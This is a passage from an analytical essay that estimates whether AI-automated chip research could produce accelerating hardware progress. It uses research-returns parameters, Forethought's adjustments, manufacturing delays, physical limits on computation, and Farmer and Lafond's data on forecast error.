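| 7.1 | 14% | 6.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 5 | 20% | 7.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 4.3 | 23% | 8.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 50% | 20 years | 3.3 years |
| 1.25 | 80% | 75 years | 5.8 years |
| 0.8 | Never | Almost 800 years | 25 years |

With full automation, a fall in r from 7.1 to 4.3 delays the thousandfold improvement by only about two months. The parallelisation exponent, λ, matters more. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1, the same improvement takes 3.7 to 4.0 years for these two values of r, although the threshold stays the same. When AI does only 30% of the work, the fall in r delays the improvement by nearly two years, so the dispute over r matters most early in a takeoff.

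The low values come from data on processor speed. Without the double counting, the values since 2003 range from 0.8 to 2.0, so even these data don't show whether fully automated research would accelerate. They also measure how fast a chip runs a single program, whereas thousands of AI researchers could work in parallel. Single-program speed would be a better guide if the research depended on a few AI systems thinking very quickly, one step after another.

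The threshold is too low if some tasks are bottlenecks. In the multiplicative formula, enough AI work on automated tasks can make up for slow human work on the others. But if a new chip cannot go ahead until a human has finished a test, more AI work elsewhere does not help. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks as long as AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

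Less automation is also required when AI improves its own software as well as hardware. In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automated software research leads to a singularity (infinite growth in the model) within six years, even though AI automates only 5% of the work in other sectors. With hardware alone and an r of 7.1, the required share would be 14%.

### Forethought's adjustments

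The historical r describes all spending on chip research, including equipment and materials, while AI would at first replace only the researchers' thinking. Davidson and colleagues adjust r for this and two other differences in a 2025 note for the research organisation Forethought, which they describe as rough. The first column of numbers below follows their steps, and the others apply the same proportional changes to lower starting values.

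| Step | Forethought | From 4.3 | From 2 | From 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All research inputs | 5 | 4.3 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Cognitive labour only (× 0.6) | 3 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Better chips also make AI more capable (× 2) | 6 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Returns decline over time (× 2/3) | 4 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Final value without the capability step | 2 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The starting value of 5 is Davidson's recent estimate for graphics processors, so the later cut from 6 to 4 doesn't double-count the fall in r after Dennard scaling ended. That estimate may be too high for AI chips, since it includes gains that designers can't repeat. Starting from 4 instead would give a final value of 3.2.

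The second step assumes that cognitive labour makes up 60% of research inputs. If doubling all inputs produces five doublings of chip technology, doubling only the labour then produces three. The true share may differ, but r stays above 1 at this step for any share above 20%, which is the automation threshold for an r of 5. A more serious problem is that labour and equipment may not substitute for each other so easily. If every new idea needs a test run in a factory, the return to labour alone will fall as AI labour grows, unless companies build more test capacity.

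Counting capability gains raises r the most but has the least evidence. Better chips let a company run more copies of an AI researcher and also train a more capable one. Davidson and colleagues suggest that this might roughly double r, but give no measurement of how much better an AI becomes at chip research when its developers have twice the computing power. They acknowledge that the feedback is weaker if extra computing power doesn't make AI more intelligent. Leaving out this step halves the final value to 2, still above 1. But a starting value of 2 then ends below 1, so under the processor-speed estimates, progress accelerates only if the capability gain is included.

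How much to allow for declining returns depends on what causes the decline. In Davidson's figures, r fell from 7.1 to 4.3 between 1989 and 2013, the midpoints of the two periods, while FLOP/$ rose by a factor of about 300,000. If r falls as chips improve, a further fall of one third at the same pace would take another 30,000-fold improvement. If r falls with time, it would take about 19 years. A takeoff lasting a few years could bring forward a decline caused by progress, but would end before time alone had lowered r much. It is more plausible that r falls with progress, because the easiest improvements run out as researchers find them.

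Davidson and colleagues lower their estimate further, without specifying by how much, because experts believe that current chip technology is approaching its limits. They then estimate a "very roughly" 65% probability that the chip technology loop alone would sustain accelerating progress, ignoring obstacles such as regulation.

The 65% is hard to derive from the values of r. If the median is 4 and the uncertainty is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation would have to be a factor of about 37 for r to have a 35% chance of being below 1. Even with a median of 2, it would have to be a factor of 6. The 65% therefore probably includes doubts about the whole approach, such as whether more intelligence would help much with chip research. Settling the historical value of r would remove only a small part of these doubts.

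The chip loop also doesn't have to sustain acceleration alone. Davidson and colleagues add its r to that of software research, which they put at around 1, and raise the probability of sustained acceleration to about 75% for the two loops together. An r of 0.8 for chips would be enough if r for software were above 0.2, because the sum would exceed 1. But both values could be low for the same reason, for example if research depends heavily on things other than intelligence.

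### AI researchers and human researchers

The historical estimates come from decades in which research effort usually grew by 4–10% a year, whereas automation could multiply effort within a year or two. The initial speedup in progress would depend on λ rather than r, and the historical data are too smooth to estimate λ from. If λ were 0.5, for example, a tenfold jump in effort would make progress only 3.2 times as fast.

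AI researchers could have a higher λ than human ones, because the chip industry may have had to hire less able people as it grew, while a company can copy its best AI as often as its computers allow. But their λ could also be lower, because copies of one system may have similar ideas and duplicate more of each other's work than people with different training and experience do.

AI may also take longer to learn chip research than software research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, point out that much of the relevant knowledge passes from master to apprentice in companies that don't develop AI, so there is little data to train on. Checking an idea also often requires a physical experiment. For both reasons, they expect AI to automate software research first.

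Better designs then have to be manufactured. According to Davidson and colleagues, factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but printing as many chips as already exist might take about a year. They base the one-year estimate on Nvidia's AI chip revenue, which had been doubling roughly every 12 months. Improvements to EUV machines take longer, because ASML has to build the machines and chipmakers have to install them.

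These delays would soon limit an acceleration. With full automation, an r of 4.3 and a first doubling that takes a year, the fourth doubling should take only 2.4 months. By then designs would be improving faster than factories could replace the chips the AI researchers run on, and a higher r would make little difference. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to shorten the delays too, but we can't infer from the historical value of r how quickly it could do so.

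### Distance from physical limits

No value of r above zero can hold forever, because physics limits how efficient a computer can be. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chip technology could improve about 100-fold within the current paradigm and about a millionfold in total. Davidson and colleagues equate a millionfold gain in computing power with about two advances in capability as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

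The total assumes that chips approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) gives this minimum as 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A graphics processor uses about 1.5 × 10⁻¹² joules to multiply and add two numbers, according to Dally's figures. If that operation erases about a thousand bits, the processor uses roughly 500,000 times the minimum, so a millionfold gain is about right. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use less energy than the limit.

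Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that the energy efficiency of today's type of circuit could improve by a further 50 to 1,000 times. This range includes Forethought's 100-fold estimate for the current paradigm. But both estimates concern energy, and FLOP/$ also depends on what a chip costs to make. Cheaper manufacturing could keep raising FLOP/$ after energy efficiency stops improving, until electricity becomes the main cost.

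Past forecasts of limits have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. Markov recalls that, according to a basic rule of optics, light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres should not have been able to print 65-nanometre features, yet manufacturers used it to print much finer ones. But the industry also once expected 10-gigahertz processors at the 45-nanometre node and got 3 to 4 gigahertz. Bounds from basic physics would have allowed Moore's law to continue for another 150 or 600 years, while the industry's own roadmap projected 10 to 20. Markov concludes that most known limits are either too loose to matter or possible to get around, and that reasonably tight ones are rare.

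One of the tighter limits is the spacing of atoms, which Markov says restricts even radical devices to about one per nanometre. Transistors at TSMC's 2-nanometre node are on average about 65 nanometres apart, so a single layer of devices could become at most about 4,200 times denser. The rest of a millionfold gain would have to come from stacking layers, better design or cheaper production.

If cumulative effort grows by 17% a year and r stays constant, chips would use up the 100-fold gain in about four years at an r of 7.1 and about six years at 4.3. A forecaster who keeps r constant for longer than that assumes that a new paradigm will arrive in time and give the same returns as the old one.

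The *Takeoff speeds report* avoids this assumption by lowering r as FLOP/$ rises, so that r approaches zero near the limit. *GATE* also lets its users set a limit on hardware efficiency separately from the returns to research. A simple way to write such a decline is

r = r₀ · (1 − x/L)

Here r₀ is the value today, x is the improvement from today in factors of ten, and L is the total improvement that physics allows. The next table uses this formula to show how far chips would improve under full automation before progress stopped accelerating. Acceleration stops before r falls to 1, because the fall in r itself slows progress.

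| r today | If 100-fold improvement is possible | If millionfold improvement is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 19-fold | 53,000-fold |
| 5.2 | 15-fold | 26,000-fold |
| 4.3 | 13-fold | 15,000-fold |
| 1.25 | No acceleration | 6-fold |

In the first three rows, the limit matters far more than r. Lowering r from 7.1 to 4.3 shortens the accelerating phase by about two doublings at most, while lowering the limit from a millionfold to 100-fold shortens it by about ten. The straight-line decline is only one possibility. Returns might hold up until chips are close to the limit and then collapse, which would lengthen the accelerating phase. They might also recover for a time with a new paradigm, as Davidson notes.

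### How far ahead technology trends can be extrapolated

Even without a takeoff, forecasts of technology become less accurate the further ahead they extend. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) measured how quickly accuracy falls, using cost records for 53 improving technologies, including transistors and beer. For many past dates, Farmer and Lafond calculated the average rate of decline in cost over the preceding six years, projected it forward by up to 20 years and compared the result with actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts.

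They treat progress as a random walk with drift. The logarithm of cost falls by a fixed amount each year, plus or minus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shocks. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead, the expected squared error is roughly proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the accumulating shocks and the second from the error in the estimated trend. Actual errors grew with the horizon in about this way, but they were larger than independent shocks would produce because years of unusually fast or slow progress tended to be followed by similar years.

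Farmer and Lafond have 38 years of transistor data, in which the logarithm of cost fell by an average of 0.50 a year, with yearly shocks of 0.24. Putting these figures into their full formula, which allows for correlation between years, gives the following errors.

| Years ahead | Predicted fall in cost | Typical error (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | Factor of 1.3 |
| 5 | 12-fold | Factor of 2.1 |
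| 10 | 150-fold | Factor of 3.2 |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | Factor of 6.1 |

The ten-year error is almost as large as the difference between the results for the two disputed values of r. With cumulative effort growing by 5.4% a year, FLOP/$ after ten years would be 4.5 times as high with an r of 7.1 as with an r of 4.3. If FLOP/$ varies as much as transistor costs did, ten years of new data might not be enough to clearly distinguish the two values.

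Farmer and Lafond's results give some support to extrapolation. Their records include several sudden changes of trend, but these were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless. They found no significant bias at horizons of up to 11 years. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though they had much less data for those longer horizons.

But all these forecasts concern technologies that humans developed, and none uses data on research effort. A takeoff would change who does the research and how much they do, so forecasts of it would probably have errors at least this large. If shocks come with each improvement rather than each year, a forecast for a takeoff that compressed 20 years of progress into three would have the same error as a 20-year forecast, a factor of about six.
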